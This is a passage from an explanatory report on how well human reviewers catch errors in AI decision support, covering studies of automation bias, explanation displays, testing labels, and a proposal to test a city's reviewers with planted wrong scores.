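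When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the other group, after adjustment for age, skill at the task and some other differences. The cadets were much better at the task. They answered 77% of practice rounds correctly, while the other group answered 52% correctly, which is close to guessing. The adjustment may not fully account for that advantage, so the result is only modest evidence for the effect of training.

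Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this may be weak evidence of widespread distrust. The number of trials in this analysis is about what one would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the person's first answer. If so, the analysis counted people who were right from the start and kept their answer as having rejected the advice. Rejecting good advice can still be disastrous, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

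Reviewers may also become less careful as a system improves. Lyell and Coiera (2016), whom Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Other people ignore the system. In one review Meyer cites, clinicians used decision support in only 34% of the situations where it was available. A person who notices a problem may lack the time or the authority to act on it. At Minab, commanders approved strikes despite warnings about old intelligence.

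### Which displays help

Newer research gives little reason to rely on heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another study, 118 people without medical expertise preferred, better understood and had more trust in explanations that showed how an image would have to change for the AI to change its answer. However, trust is useful only if people trust the model less when it is wrong.

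Different kinds of supporting information can also have much the same effect. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three displays among 121 people. One showed the model's general performance, another how much each symptom contributed to its answer, and the third similar cases. Participants detected 60% to 62% of infections with each display.

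Telling people how well a system has been tested can influence those who understand it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The difference in wording had little effect on the comparison group. But the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it also gave wrong advice more influence. The statement should therefore describe results on cases like the one on the screen. A fire chief would learn more from "tested on 14 converted warehouses, wrong on 5" than from a high overall accuracy.

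Romeo and Conti (2025), in a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs prompt people to think critically and check the advice for themselves. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. For the city, this means putting the inspector's photographs beside the score and making the original file easy to open. The software could also ask an officer for her own judgement before showing her the score, as the West Point experiment did, although it did not test whether the order matters.

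The city can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by including a few invented files with deliberately wrong scores in a training exercise. If the reviewers correct only two of ten wrong scores, the city should not count on them to catch a fault that its other tests have missed.
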